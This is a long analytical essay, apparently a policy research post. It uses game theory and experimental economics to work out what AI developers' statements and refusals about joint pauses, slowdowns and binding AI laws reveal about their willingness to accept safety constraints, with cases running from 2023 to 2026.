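AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks companies' safety commitments, recommends that labs make conditional commitments to measures that would be good if every frontier lab took them but burdensome and ineffective if only one did. It adds that a lab should explain how it could get assurance that the others will act. Without that explanation, two companies can each promise to stop if the other does, and both can keep racing without breaking their promises.

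Escrow would solve this problem. Each company would sign the same binding agreement and leave its signed copy with a neutral party, which would release the copies only once every company had signed. No company would have to stop first, and one that refused to sign could no longer blame its rivals. Treaties often work in a similar way. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took effect only after 55 countries had ratified it, including enough industrialised countries to account for at least 55 per cent of all industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Russia's ratification in 2004 met the last condition.

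American companies have a legal reason to hesitate, since competitors that agree to restrict what they produce may violate antitrust law. Amodei suggested limited exemptions for cooperation on safety, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* Huamani and Chan reported that Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or for legislation before addressing AI safety. Altman's statement makes it harder for OpenAI to cite antitrust law as a reason for doing nothing, though a lawyer might still advise it against a formal agreement to stop training.

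An agreement also needs a specific trigger, because a promise to stop "if the risks become serious" lets each company decide that they haven't. In Alaga and Schuett's scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses certain work, and other developers pause related work once they are notified. They resume only when they have met agreed safety thresholds. The scheme makes a joint pause more likely, partly because the pause is narrow and temporary. However, developers of the deadlock type also give up less in a narrow pause, so a proposer learns less when a developer agrees to one.

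Verification can make a developer of the assurance type confident enough to pause. Suppose the developer thinks an unmonitored rival has a 0.5 probability of keeping a promise to pause, and that inspectors would deter half of the cheating. The probability that the rival pauses then rises to 0.75, above the two thirds the developer needs. Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down.

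*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) formally models promises that take effect only if both sides sign. Two teams race to develop AI over many rounds. In each round a team either takes safety precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or skips them. The winner gets a large prize, but a team that skipped precautions may lose everything in a disaster. Successful strategies spread because other teams copy them.

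Suppose skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast. If the chance of disaster is below a third, the extra speed is worth the risk for both teams. If it is above about 78 per cent, precautions spread without any agreement. Between those levels, both teams would be better off taking precautions, but skipping them is the strategy that spreads. An agreement is most useful in this range.

When teams can make agreements, the most successful strategy in the lower part of this range is a conditional promise. A team using it takes precautions if the other team signs, skips them if the other refuses, and punishes a partner that signs and then cheats. The punishment slows both teams. Nobody punishes a team that openly refuses to sign, so a team that intends to take risks has little reason to lie about it, and its refusal is evidence of that intention.

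If punishing a cheat slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some of those who sign and then cheat survive, so a signature is a less reliable sign that the signer will comply. This matters for AI companies because their most obvious way to punish a rival that cheats is to resume training, which ends the pause. Han and colleagues found that agreements work similarly well when an outside institution punishes cheats.

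An important limitation of the model is that a disaster destroys only the winnings of the team that took the risk. If a disaster could harm everyone, restraint would be worthwhile at much lower levels of risk, and leaving honest refusers alone would be harder to justify.

### Why a selfish company might want common rules

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show how companies can profit from rules that bind them. In their analysis, one company makes a general-purpose AI model and another adapts it for a particular use. The two companies share the revenue and are not rivals.

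A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose each unit of safety makes the product worth 4 more, which the two companies split equally, and each company pays the square of the number of units it contributes. Each company contributes 1 unit, because beyond that its added cost exceeds its half of the added revenue. The product then has 2 units of safety, and each company earns 4 − 1 = 3.

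If a law requires only the specialist to ensure that the finished product has 1.6 units of safety, the model maker can contribute nothing and let the specialist provide all of it. The model maker's earnings then rise to 3.2, the specialist's fall to 0.64, and the product is less safe than without the law. If the law instead requires 1.5 units from each company, the product has 3 units and both companies earn 3.75. Each had been contributing too little because the other received half the benefit, and this law makes both contribute more.

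A model maker may profit from rules on the firms that use its models, so its support for those rules is poor evidence that it would accept constraints on itself. Its support for rules that also bind it is better evidence, though it could support them without any concern for the public.

The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a 2026 working paper that reaches a similar conclusion about rivals. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. When more firms compete, each devotes a larger share to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Firms may keep racing even when the expected value of success is negative, because a catastrophe would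 harm them whether or not they took part.

Bueno de Mesquita concludes that companies may support regulation because it relieves them of the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with competitors. On this account, a chief executive who warns of disaster, spends billions on AI and asks for a law that covers everyone may be consistent. The executive may also be selfish, but that matters little to a proposer who only wants to know whether the company would accept the law.

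In the Chicago model, if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly, its rivals should slow down too, which can leave everyone better off. This result challenges the companies' claim that slowing down alone is pointless. Amodei believes in a milder version of this, which he calls a race to the top. In his November essay, he describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done this. Zvi likes the tactic but objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which encourages its rivals to race as well.

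### The 2023 pause letter and the 2025 hunger strikes

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In a passage reproduced by the Longterm Wiki, the signatories wrote that developers should build powerful systems only once people were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors, with governments imposing a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly.

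A handful of companies could have met the letter's terms without a treaty. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that none of the leading ones stopped and that research continued. Their refusal is not strong evidence of deadlock, because the letter only asked for a joint pause and did not offer an enforceable one. A developer of the assurance type would also have kept training if it doubted that its rivals would stop.

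Elon Musk signed the letter after registering his own AI company, xAI, earlier that month, and he announced the company in July. Both an assurance type and a dilemma type would ask for a joint pause and then race if they didn't get one, so this apparent hypocrisy doesn't show which type he was. A more serious problem is that the pause would have restricted Musk very little. xAI had no system as powerful as GPT-4, so it could have kept working while OpenAI paused.

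In September 2025 two activists went on hunger strike outside AI companies' offices with different demands. Guido Reichstadter, outside Anthropic in San Francisco, wanted the company to stop. All three types of developer would refuse to stop alone, so Anthropic's refusal was not evidence of whether it would stop if others did. Michaël Trazzi, outside Google DeepMind in London, asked Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would halt work on frontier models if the other major AI companies agreed to do the same, a condition that only those companies could have met.

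Hassabis made no such statement during the strike. Four months later, at Davos, he gave nearly the answer Trazzi had wanted. He may have agreed all along but not wanted to reward a hunger strike, in which case his silence was poor evidence of his views. But Trazzi had asked him to commit to a pause if a few companies agreed, and at Davos his condition was that every company and every country agree. A developer that agreed to a joint pause only when one was very unlikely would have behaved the same way.

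### From Davos to Hassabis's standards body

At Davos, Amodei said he would prefer a slower pace and thought it would be better for the world, but that a deal binding both sides to slow down would be very hard to enforce. Only governments could have met his condition or Hassabis's, and Transformer pointed out that the other big story at Davos was the breakdown of cooperation between governments. A joint slowdown was so unlikely that the two men risked almost nothing by answering as they did.

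The next month, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone. This is compatible with Amodei's remarks at Davos, where he had asked for an agreement that bound others. On 4 June, according to Axios, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. Building a mechanism is a smaller step than using it, but once it exists, a company can no longer say that a joint pause is impossible to organise. A deadlock type would therefore have some reason not to ask for one.

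Hassabis made a more specific proposal in July. The United States would set up a standards body, and developers would share new models with it 30 days before launch. If the body found major risks, frontier labs could coordinate a slowdown, as Semafor reported. This condition is much easier to meet than the one at Davos, because the American government could create the body without China's help. The plan also specifies what would trigger a slowdown, though people could disagree about what counts as "major risks".

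If there were a 20 per cent chance that the US government would create such a body, and a 30 per cent chance that the body would then find a major risk, the chance of a slowdown would be 6 per cent. That is just above the 5 per cent at which the deadlock type in the earlier example would stop making promises, so the proposal is better evidence than the answer at Davos, at least about Hassabis. He also supported Amodei's essay in September, before he stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive.

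### The employees' letter

More than 1,200 employees signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July. They asked the American government to back an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They did not ask for a pause, but the text Zvi reproduced says that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time". Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague.

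OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language. The companies' endorsements are therefore weaker evidence than those of the employees, some of whom went further than the text. Leo Gao of OpenAI, for example, wrote that surviving would require coordination to slow the race.

The government has some power to hold companies back. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because of officials' concerns. Neither measure required every country to agree. But both restricted access to finished models, and the letter's signatories wanted a way to control how fast companies develop new ones.

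Many people in government and business had reason not to want a pause. By then, about 40 per cent of the American stock market depended on expectations about AI, according to Axios. In September the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States could not pause because China would not. He was refusing to pause alone, so his remark is weak evidence of whether he would accept an enforceable pause that included China.

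OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra five weeks after the letter. Three days later, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. The release and the warning are easy to reconcile if OpenAI is an assurance or dilemma type that expects its rivals to continue, but a deadlock type would have released the model too.

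### Amodei's plan for slowing down

Amodei's September plan was more precise about who would have to act. Companies in democratic countries would go first, followed by governments worldwide. He also suggested checkpoints at defined levels of capability. According to NDTV Profit, a developer whose model reached one would need evidence of specific safety properties before advancing the model further or deploying it.

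He ranked possible agreements between governments from easiest to hardest, in a list that Huamani and Chan summarise: a ban on obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons; testing before release; a speed limit on AI that improves itself; and a full pause. Governments are more likely to agree on the speed limit than on a full pause, so a developer's support for the speed limit is more informative.

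The US and Chinese governments, which mattered most, were unenthusiastic. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that whoever wins AI wins, and that China's Global Times accused Amodei of trying to hold back Chinese AI. Trump's remark, unlike Bessent's, suggests that he wants the race itself, as a deadlock type does. Later that month, however, the White House agreed to set up an incident hotline with China, which Amodei welcomed.

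Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Musk endorsed Amodei's call for slower development but added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Musk was therefore agreeing to something other than what Amodei had asked for. He may only have been predicting what other companies would do, but his endorsement is poor evidence that xAI would accept a limit on research.

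Anthropic acted without waiting for all of Amodei's conditions to be met. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, it admitted evaluators, postponed its next pretraining run and adopted its 14-day wait, and it also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.

Small unilateral steps can help bring about a joint pause. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood argued that a country could reduce Cold War tension by announcing a modest concession, carrying it out and inviting the other side to match it. If Anthropic adopted a short wait and OpenAI or Google did the same, Anthropic could be more confident that they would also join a longer one.

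The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the 14-day wait is far too short. In September he had compared Amodei's plan to driving at 90 kilometres an hour near a cliff in thick fog and slowing to 50, when the only safe choice is to stop. After the November essay he changed the 50 to 85. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that reaching a critical level of capability might take six more generations of models, in which case a 14-day wait for each would add 84 days in total. His main question is whether the wait would make anyone safe, but its shortness also makes it less useful as evidence, since a deadlock type could accept it too.

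Amodei has called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable." A developer that considered a joint pause only infeasible could be an assurance type with little trust in its rivals. Calling it undesirable too suggests that Anthropic might prefer a joint race to a joint halt. Zvi presumes that Amodei would oppose even a pause that included everyone. Yet Amodei wants every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic may therefore be a deadlock type on a complete halt and an assurance or dilemma type on a short delay.

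He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. This condition does not require any rival or government to act, so Anthropic could not use competition as an excuse to continue. But it depends entirely on what Anthropic believes, and Zvi found no explanation of why Amodei thinks he would recognise the danger and then stop.

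## What a series of proposals reveals

Amodei's answers about a pause leave a wide range of constraints that Anthropic might or might not accept. A proposer can try to narrow such a range by making several offers. Suppose tolerance lies between 0 and 100, and a developer refuses a constraint with a strictness of 60 and later accepts one of 30. The proposer can conclude that the developer's tolerance is between 30 and 60 only if the developer answered each proposal as though it were the last. But developers know that more proposals will follow and that the proposer learns from their answers, and either fact can lead a developer to refuse a constraint it would be willing to accept.

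### Waiting for a milder offer

Suppose a developer that accepts a demand gains its tolerance minus the demand's strictness, and one that refuses gains nothing. A developer with a tolerance of 80 then gains 20 by accepting a demand of 60, perhaps in legal certainty and public trust, and it would accept if it expected no other offer. If it knows that refusing will bring a second and final demand of 30, it can gain 50 by waiting. With a discount factor of 0.5, meaning that one unit received in the next round is worth half a unit today, that later gain is worth 25. This is more than the 20 it would gain by accepting now, so the developer refuses the demand of 60.

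In general, a developer accepts the first demand only if:

tolerance − 60 ≥ discount factor × (tolerance − 30)

At a discount factor of 0.5, a developer accepts 60 only if its tolerance is at least 90. Refusing 60 therefore shows only that its tolerance is below 90. If it then accepts 30, its tolerance is between 30 and 90. If every tolerance was equally likely at the start, the best estimate is now 60, while the naive reading gives 45.

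At a discount factor of 0.8, a developer would need a tolerance of 180 to accept the first demand, but the scale stops at 100. Every developer therefore refuses, and we can't infer anything about its tolerance from the refusal. The same is true at any discount factor above about 0.57. The prospect of a second offer raises the tolerance needed even if the developer isn't certain the offer will come. At a discount factor of 0.5, a developer that sees a 50% chance of a second offer needs a tolerance of 70, rather than 60, to accept a first demand of 60.

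Developers have some reason to expect weaker proposals later. After Governor Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, California passed a weaker law in 2025. A company may therefore oppose a bill it could accept, in the hope of a weaker one.

A proposer could announce that it will never lower its demand, but developers may not believe it. Ronald Coase explained the difficulty in *Durability and Monopoly* (1972) with the example of a durable-good seller that has no competitors. Once the most eager buyers have paid a high price, the company gains by cutting the price for everyone else. Buyers foresee this and wait. Coase conjectured that if the company can change its price quickly enough, it has to charge close to its costs from the start. Similarly, after a developer refuses a proposal, the proposer has reason to think the developer's tolerance is low and to prefer a mild constraint to none.

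Gul, Sonnenschein and Wilson (1985), in *Foundation of Dynamic Monopoly and the Coase Conjecture*, proved the Coase conjecture for cases in which buyers respond only to the current price. They also showed that the same mathematics describes a seller who makes repeated offers to one buyer without knowing how much that buyer values the good. A legislature that makes repeated proposals to one developer is in the same position.

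In one of their examples, half the buyers value the good at 3 and half at 1, the discount factor is 0.5, and the seller charges 2 and then 1. A buyer who values the good at 3 gains 1 by paying 2 now, or gains 2 by waiting to pay 1, which is also worth 1 today. Buyers who value it at 3 would not pay more than 2.5, so a seller who asked for 2.6 would be wrong to conclude from their refusal that the good was worth less than 2.6 to them.

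In another of their examples, the proposer can always make another demand. The table rescales this example to tolerances between 0 and 100 and assumes the proposer wants the strictest constraint it can get. The last column gives the average strictness the proposer obtains, discounted for delay, with a developer that never accepts counted as 0.

| Discount factor | First demand | Tolerance needed to accept it | Average result |
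|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41 | 59 | 21 |
| 0.8 | 31 | 69 | 15 |
| 0.99 | 9 | 91 | 5 |

If everyone believed that a single demand of 50 was final, half of developers would accept it and the average result would be 25. Being able to ask again leaves the proposer worse off. With a discount factor of 0.99, which might describe a campaign group that makes a new demand every few weeks, the proposer starts with a demand of only 9. A developer needs a tolerance of 91 to accept even that, because the next demand will be milder.

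In this example, an observer learns more from when a developer accepts than from how strict the accepted demand is. At a discount factor of 0.99, the third demand is about 7.5, and the developers that accept it have tolerances between 75 and 83. An observer who looked only at the demand they accepted would think they could barely tolerate any constraint.

That calculation requires knowing what the developer expected, which theory often can't determine. Gul and colleagues found that when some buyers value a good at barely more than it costs to make, many price paths are consistent with everyone behaving rationally. An observer who knew the range of tolerances and the discount factor exactly could therefore still be wrong about which developers would accept a given demand.

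A proposer that can't return quickly with a new offer has an advantage here. A legislature that takes up AI bills once every two years gives developers more reason to accept now than a regulator that can revise its offer monthly. Gul and colleagues make the related point that a seller whose costs rise when it produces faster can credibly promise not to flood the market soon, and so can keep some of its power over the price.

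### Avoiding a stricter demand

A developer may also refuse a proposal because it expects accepting to lead to a harder demand. This is called the ratchet effect, and it was one possible reason for a company to stay out of the White House Accord.

Suppose a developer with a tolerance of 50 faces a demand of 30. If it accepts, it gains 20 now, but the proposer learns that the developer can bear more and later demands 50, leaving no further gain. If it refuses, the proposer concludes that the developer can bear little and later demands only 10, for a gain of 40. At a discount factor of 0.8, that later gain is worth 32 today, more than the 20 from accepting, so the developer refuses a constraint well within its tolerance. At a discount factor of 0.4, the later gain is worth only 16, so the developer accepts.

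*Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) analyses this problem in planned economies. Managers held output down because a factory that produced a lot one year could expect a more demanding reward scheme the next. In the paper's model, a planner who doesn't know whether the factory is productive sets a reward scheme for one year, sees what the factory produces and then sets a new scheme. The planner can't commit to the second scheme in advance.

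A productive factory compares what it would lose this year by imitating an unproductive one with what it would gain next year if the planner underestimated it. If the loss is large, it produces as much as it profitably can and reveals that it is productive. If the loss is small, it imitates the unproductive factory and the planner learns nothing. If the loss is in between, it imitates the unproductive factory some of the time.

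The proposer's problem can produce the same partial concealment. Suppose 30 of 100 developers have a tolerance of 50, the other 70 have a tolerance of 10, and the discount factor is 0.8. If all 30 tolerant developers accepted a first demand of 30, the proposer would treat every refuser as intolerant and demand 10 next, so each tolerant developer would do better to refuse. But if all 30 refused, the proposer would do better to demand 50 from everyone, since 30 per cent of 50 is 15, which is more than the 10 that every developer would accept, and the tolerant developers would gain nothing by refusing.

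In equilibrium, when no one can gain by acting differently, an average of 12.5 of the 30 tolerant developers accept the first demand and 17.5 refuse. Of the 87.5 refusers, 20 per cent are tolerant, so the proposer is indifferent between demanding 10 and demanding 50 next. It demands 10 with probability 0.625, which makes the tolerant developers indifferent between accepting and refusing the first demand. A refusal therefore lowers the probability that a developer is tolerant only from 0.3 to 0.2, even though no intolerant developer would accept the first demand.

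The proposer can get a more honest answer by lowering its first demand or rewarding acceptance. If it lowers the first demand to 18, a tolerant developer gains 32 by accepting, as much as it could gain by refusing. A reward for accepting a demand of 30 also works if it is worth between 12 and 20. If the reward is smaller, some tolerant developers still do better by refusing, and if it is larger, intolerant developers accept too. Freixas and colleagues similarly found that the planner should, in many cases, pay a higher bonus in the first year than would be best if there were no second year.

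With more types, it may be impossible to give all of them an incentive to be honest. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, studied a similar two-period relationship governed by short-term contracts and found that no first-period scheme leads every type to reveal itself.

### Ratchet effects in experiments

The theory assumes people see that a gain now will count against them later. Cooper, Kagel and colleagues (1999), in *Gaming against managers in incentive systems*, tested this with Chinese students and with Chinese managers who had dealt with planners at work. Some participants played firms and others played planners. Over repeated rounds, those playing productive firms gradually learned to hide their productivity, though some never did. Raising the payments fivefold led significantly more players to behave strategically from the start. Describing the game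 in terms of planners and managers instead of neutral language made the managers more strategic but had little effect on the students.

AI companies have far more at stake than the players did, and their policy staff know the setting well, so developers would probably hide their tolerance more readily than the average player. The players' slow learning is a reason for caution about refusals from 2023, when companies had little experience of AI legislation and may have answered more candidly than they do now.

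Other experiments found conditions that weaken the effect. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2010) describes an earlier experiment by Ananish Chaudhuri in which most players revealed their type at once, and players in the planner's position often didn't exploit what they learned. In Charness, Kuhn and Villeval's own experiment, talented workers often held back when they had to stay with one employer. The effect nearly disappeared when workers and firms could change partners, whether workers or jobs were scarce. Talented workers could leave an employer who asked for too much if jobs were plentiful, and if jobs were scarce, they had less reason to hide their ability from an employer who might soon replace them.

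A developer is less able to protect itself by changing partners. Its response to a bill in California is public, so legislators in New York can use it too. The developer can threaten to move its offices, but it would have to stop selling in a state to escape most of that state's rules.

Cardella and Depew (2016), in *Testing for the Ratchet Effect*, gave participants a real task over two work periods and paid them for each unit completed. Participants held back substantially when high individual output would reduce their own later pay. When the cut depended on the whole group's output, they barely held back, because each preferred to work at full speed and let the others slow down. When group members could talk beforehand, they restricted their output again.

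A regulator could use this result by basing the next round of demands on how the whole industry responds. A single developer would then have less reason to refuse a constraint it finds acceptable, since its answer would affect the later demand only slightly. But there are only a few frontier developers, so each one's answer would still matter somewhat, and they can coordinate through trade associations and lobbyists. The result for groups that could communicate is therefore probably the better guide.

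Cardella and Depew also found that workers who had held back were less productive later, probably because they had practised less. If the same is true of companies, a developer that refuses audits to hide how much oversight it would tolerate also misses the chance to learn to handle them efficiently, and its real tolerance may fall towards the level it pretended to have.

The ratchet effect is difficult to detect outside a laboratory. *The Ratchet Effect*, a study of high-level managers and executives in *Management Science*, shows that earlier tests could find the effect where there was none. It proposes asking managers how difficult their targets seem and checking whether the targets seem harder after good performance. A proposer could similarly ask developers how much stricter they expect the next demand to be if they accept this one.

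### Early refusals and early acceptances

A developer can also refuse one proposer to discourage others, a motive that Freixas and colleagues mention in passing. When two firms or governments bargain repeatedly, each wants a reputation for toughness so that the other will demand less. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982), David Kreps and Robert Wilson explain how such a reputation works and why a dominant company might fight a new competitor at a loss.

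In a simple example, ten state legislatures decide in turn whether to introduce the same AI bill. Each gains 0.5 if the developer accepts the bill, loses 0.5 if the developer fights it, and gets nothing if it doesn't introduce the bill. A willing developer loses 1 by fighting a bill, loses nothing by accepting it, and gains 2 each time a legislature doesn't introduce the bill. There is a 10 per cent chance that the developer is stubborn and will fight every bill no matter how much it loses.

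If there were only one legislature, it would introduce the bill and a willing developer would accept. With ten, the first seven don't introduce it. In Kreps and Wilson's solution, a legislature doesn't introduce the bill when the probability that the developer is stubborn is above 0.5^n, where n is the number of legislatures yet to decide, including itself. For the seventh legislature, n is 4 and 0.5^4 is about 0.06, which is below the 10 per cent chance that the developer is stubborn.

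If one of the first six legislatures introduced a bill anyway, a willing developer would be as certain to fight it as a stubborn one, to protect its reputation with the remaining legislatures, so the likelihood ratio of that refusal is 1. By the eighth legislature, only a third of willing developers would still fight, so a stubborn developer would be three times as likely to refuse as a willing one. The developer would answer the last legislature honestly because there would be no later ones to influence.

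In this model, an early acceptance proves that a developer is willing, since a stubborn developer never accepts. But a willing developer that understands its position would not accept early either, so a proposer could wait a long time for an acceptance.

Joel Watson's *Starting Small and Renegotiation* (1999) gives a reason to treat early acceptances as weak evidence. Watson models two partners who don't know whether the other wants to cooperate or to betray them. They can protect themselves by starting with low stakes and raising them as the relationship survives. Almost anyone will agree to the first small step, including a partner who plans a betrayal. Each partner's behavior as the stakes rise is much stronger evidence of their intentions.

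How quickly the stakes rise affects when an unwilling developer reveals its unwillingness. Suppose the developer can break an agreement once, for a gain equal to the stakes at the time, and has a discount factor of 0.8 per round. If the stakes are about to rise from 10 to 20, breaking the agreement now is worth 10 and waiting a round is worth 16, so the developer complies for another round. If they are about to rise only to 11, waiting is worth 8.8, so it breaks the agreement now. With this discount factor, a proposer that wants to expose an unwilling developer early should raise the stakes by less than 25 per cent a round.

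OpenAI's four-month arrangement with Apollo is a small start of this kind. If OpenAI later lets the team talk freely to more of its staff, it will be accepting higher stakes. Offering complete access right after four uneventful months would be a worse test, because even an unwilling company would have had good reason to behave until then.

Osgood's plan of announced concessions also starts small, but its purpose is to change what the other side believes about one's own intentions. Andrew Kydd developed the idea in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), treating reassuring gestures as costly signals. Here the reward also depends on how the other side responds. If a reciprocated concession is worth 20 to a willing developer and 8 to an unwilling one, a cost of 12 deters the unwilling developer, but the willing one will make the concession only if it thinks the chance of reciprocation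 is at least 60 per cent. If the concession cost 19, it would need to be 95 per cent sure, and few companies are that sure that a rival or a government will reciprocate.

For Kydd, an early concession is good evidence of willingness if it is moderately large, but weak evidence if it is trivial. The absence of a large early concession is weak evidence of unwillingness, since a willing but frightened developer would hold back. By the same reasoning, the proposer can ease a developer's fear of the ratchet by making the first concession itself. For instance, a legislature might pass a strict rule that expires after two years unless renewed, and so accept the risk that too few members will vote to renew it.

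### Counting refusals

One refusal is weak evidence of unwillingness, but ten could be strong evidence if they are independent. Suppose an unwilling developer is twice as likely as a willing one to refuse any given proposal. Each refusal then doubles the odds of unwillingness, so ten independent refusals multiply them by 1,024. If the probability that the developer is willing starts at 0.3, it falls to about 0.0004.

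But if one cause explains all ten refusals, together they multiply the odds only by 2, and the probability falls to about 0.18. For example, a company might oppose every state bill because it wants a single federal law. Someone who knew that would have predicted the last nine refusals from the first, so those nine add no further evidence.

The correct calculation multiplies the odds of unwillingness by each refusal's likelihood ratio, conditional on all the earlier answers. Suppose a fifth of willing developers and a fifth of unwilling ones refuse every state bill as a matter of policy. The rest judge each bill separately, with the willing ones refusing a quarter of bills and the unwilling ones three quarters. Willing developers then refuse the first bill with probability 0.4 and unwilling ones with probability 0.8, so a single refusal again doubles the odds of unwillingness.

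| Refusals in a row | Odds of unwillingness multiplied by | Probability of willingness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.26 |

After the second refusal, further refusals make the developer look more willing to accept constraints. Even an unwilling developer would probably accept at least one bill in a long series if it judged each separately. A developer that refuses them all is therefore most likely following a blanket policy of refusal, which is equally common among willing and unwilling developers.

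If a developer refused ten bills and then accepted the eleventh, the acceptance would rule out a blanket policy of refusal, and the ten refusals would count as separate judgements. In this example, the developer would almost certainly be unwilling to accept constraints. This result assumes that blanket policies are equally common among willing and unwilling developers, and a real observer would have to guess how common they are. But it shows that counting refusals alone can be badly misleading in either direction.

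Refusals by different companies can share a cause too, because companies belong to the same trade associations and read the same legal advice. Refusals of different bills can also share a cause. If ten legislatures copy one text, a developer that objects to its definition of a frontier model will object ten times. The same applies to acceptances. The six companies that signed the White House Accord faced the same president and the same public pressure in the same week, so their signatures are not six independent pieces of evidence about the industry.

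### Designing the sequence

A proposer can avoid some of these problems by choosing its offers in advance and changing only one term at a time. Suppose a developer refuses a court-enforced 60-day wait that binds it alone, then accepts a 14-day wait that it enforces itself and that also binds all its rivals. Three terms have changed, so the proposer can't tell which mattered. If the proposer had kept the 60 days and the court but extended the rule to rivals, an acceptance would have suggested that the developer first refused because of competition.

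Testing three terms one at a time takes up to three further proposals, and it can still miss a developer that would accept only if two terms changed together. A proposer that gets three more refusals should try changing pairs of terms before concluding that the developer would refuse everything.

The proposer should also commit to the sequence of demands, so that developers have less reason to wait for a milder one or fear a stricter one. The demands can still change from one proposal to the next. In the ratchet example, the developer with a tolerance of 50 refused 30 because refusing would lower the next demand from 50 to 10. If the next demand will be 50 regardless of its answer, the developer gains 20 by accepting now and nothing by refusing, so it accepts. A law could therefore tighten on a fixed schedule, or whenever models reach a stated level of capability, without giving developers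 a reason to hide their tolerance, as long as the tightening doesn't depend on how readily they accepted the first step.

Freixas and colleagues point out that a planner never does worse by committing, because it could always commit to what it would have done anyway. They then consider why planners rarely commit: a planner can usually change the scheme at will, a successor may not feel bound by it, long-term plans are expensive to design, and new information arrives. All four reasons apply to AI law. The last is especially serious because a schedule written in 2023 would have had to anticipate the models of 2026. Tying the schedule to measured capabilities solves part of this problem, but a legislature can still repeal its own statute.

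A commitment may have little effect if developers don't believe it. KyungMin Kim modelled a seller who may have committed to a price, with buyers unsure whether she has. Unless buyers think it likely enough that she is committed, she charges the same low price as a seller who never committed. A proposer should therefore commit in public and in a way that would be embarrassing or difficult to undo.

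The proposer should also record the developer's stated reason for each refusal. The reason may be false, but a later offer can test it. Suppose a developer says it objects only to a bill's definition of a covered model, and the proposer corrects the definition and changes nothing else. Suppose also that a sincere developer would accept the new version with probability 0.8, and one making an excuse would accept with probability 0.2. A second refusal then multiplies the odds that the objection was an excuse by 4. The proposer should write down its estimates of these probabilities before the developer answers, because almost any answer can seem to confirm what the proposer already believed.

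Finally, a developer's tolerance can change during a long series of proposals. In 2023 Amodei thought a pause made little sense, but by 2026 he wanted to slow down, so an observer who treated his early view as permanent would have been wrong. Observers can allow for such changes by giving old answers less weight. Suppose that each year there is a 25 per cent chance that an event such as a change of chief executive or a frightening incident replaces a developer's tolerance with a fresh draw from the original distribution. If a refusal lowered the probability of willingness from 0.3 to 0.18, the probability would rise back to about 0.25 after three years.

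The proposer can check whether a developer's position has changed by repeating an old offer word for word. If a developer refused a 60-day wait in one year and accepts the identical text two years later, the design of the offer can't explain the difference. Either the developer has become more willing to accept constraints or it no longer expects a better offer. The proposer can investigate the second possibility by asking what the developer thinks would happen if it refused again.

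## Responses to binding laws, 2023 to 2026

A developer's answer to a bill is better evidence than its answer to a general proposal, because a bill that passes will bind the developer even if it later changes its mind. Between 2023 and 2026, lawmakers in Europe and the United States put at least eight binding proposals to the same few companies. Nobody designed these proposals as a test, so their strictness, jurisdiction and date usually changed together, and it is often hard to tell which one changed a developer's answer.

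### The proposals

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares most of these proposals as they stood in June 2026. It finds that the most demanding American bills failed, while milder ones, close to what companies already did, became law. The table also includes the later proposals. SB stands for Senate Bill and AB for Assembly Bill.

| Proposal | Main duties | Enforcement | Outcome |
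|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for the largest general-purpose models | Evaluate models, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the models | Fines of up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million | Law since 2024 |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophe, be able to shut models down, hire auditors | Lawsuits and civil penalties | Governor Newsom vetoed it |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents | Civil penalties | In force since January 2026 |
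| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents | Civil penalties | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | As in SB 53, plus a yearly outside audit of compliance | Civil penalties, no private lawsuits | Law; audits start in 2028 |
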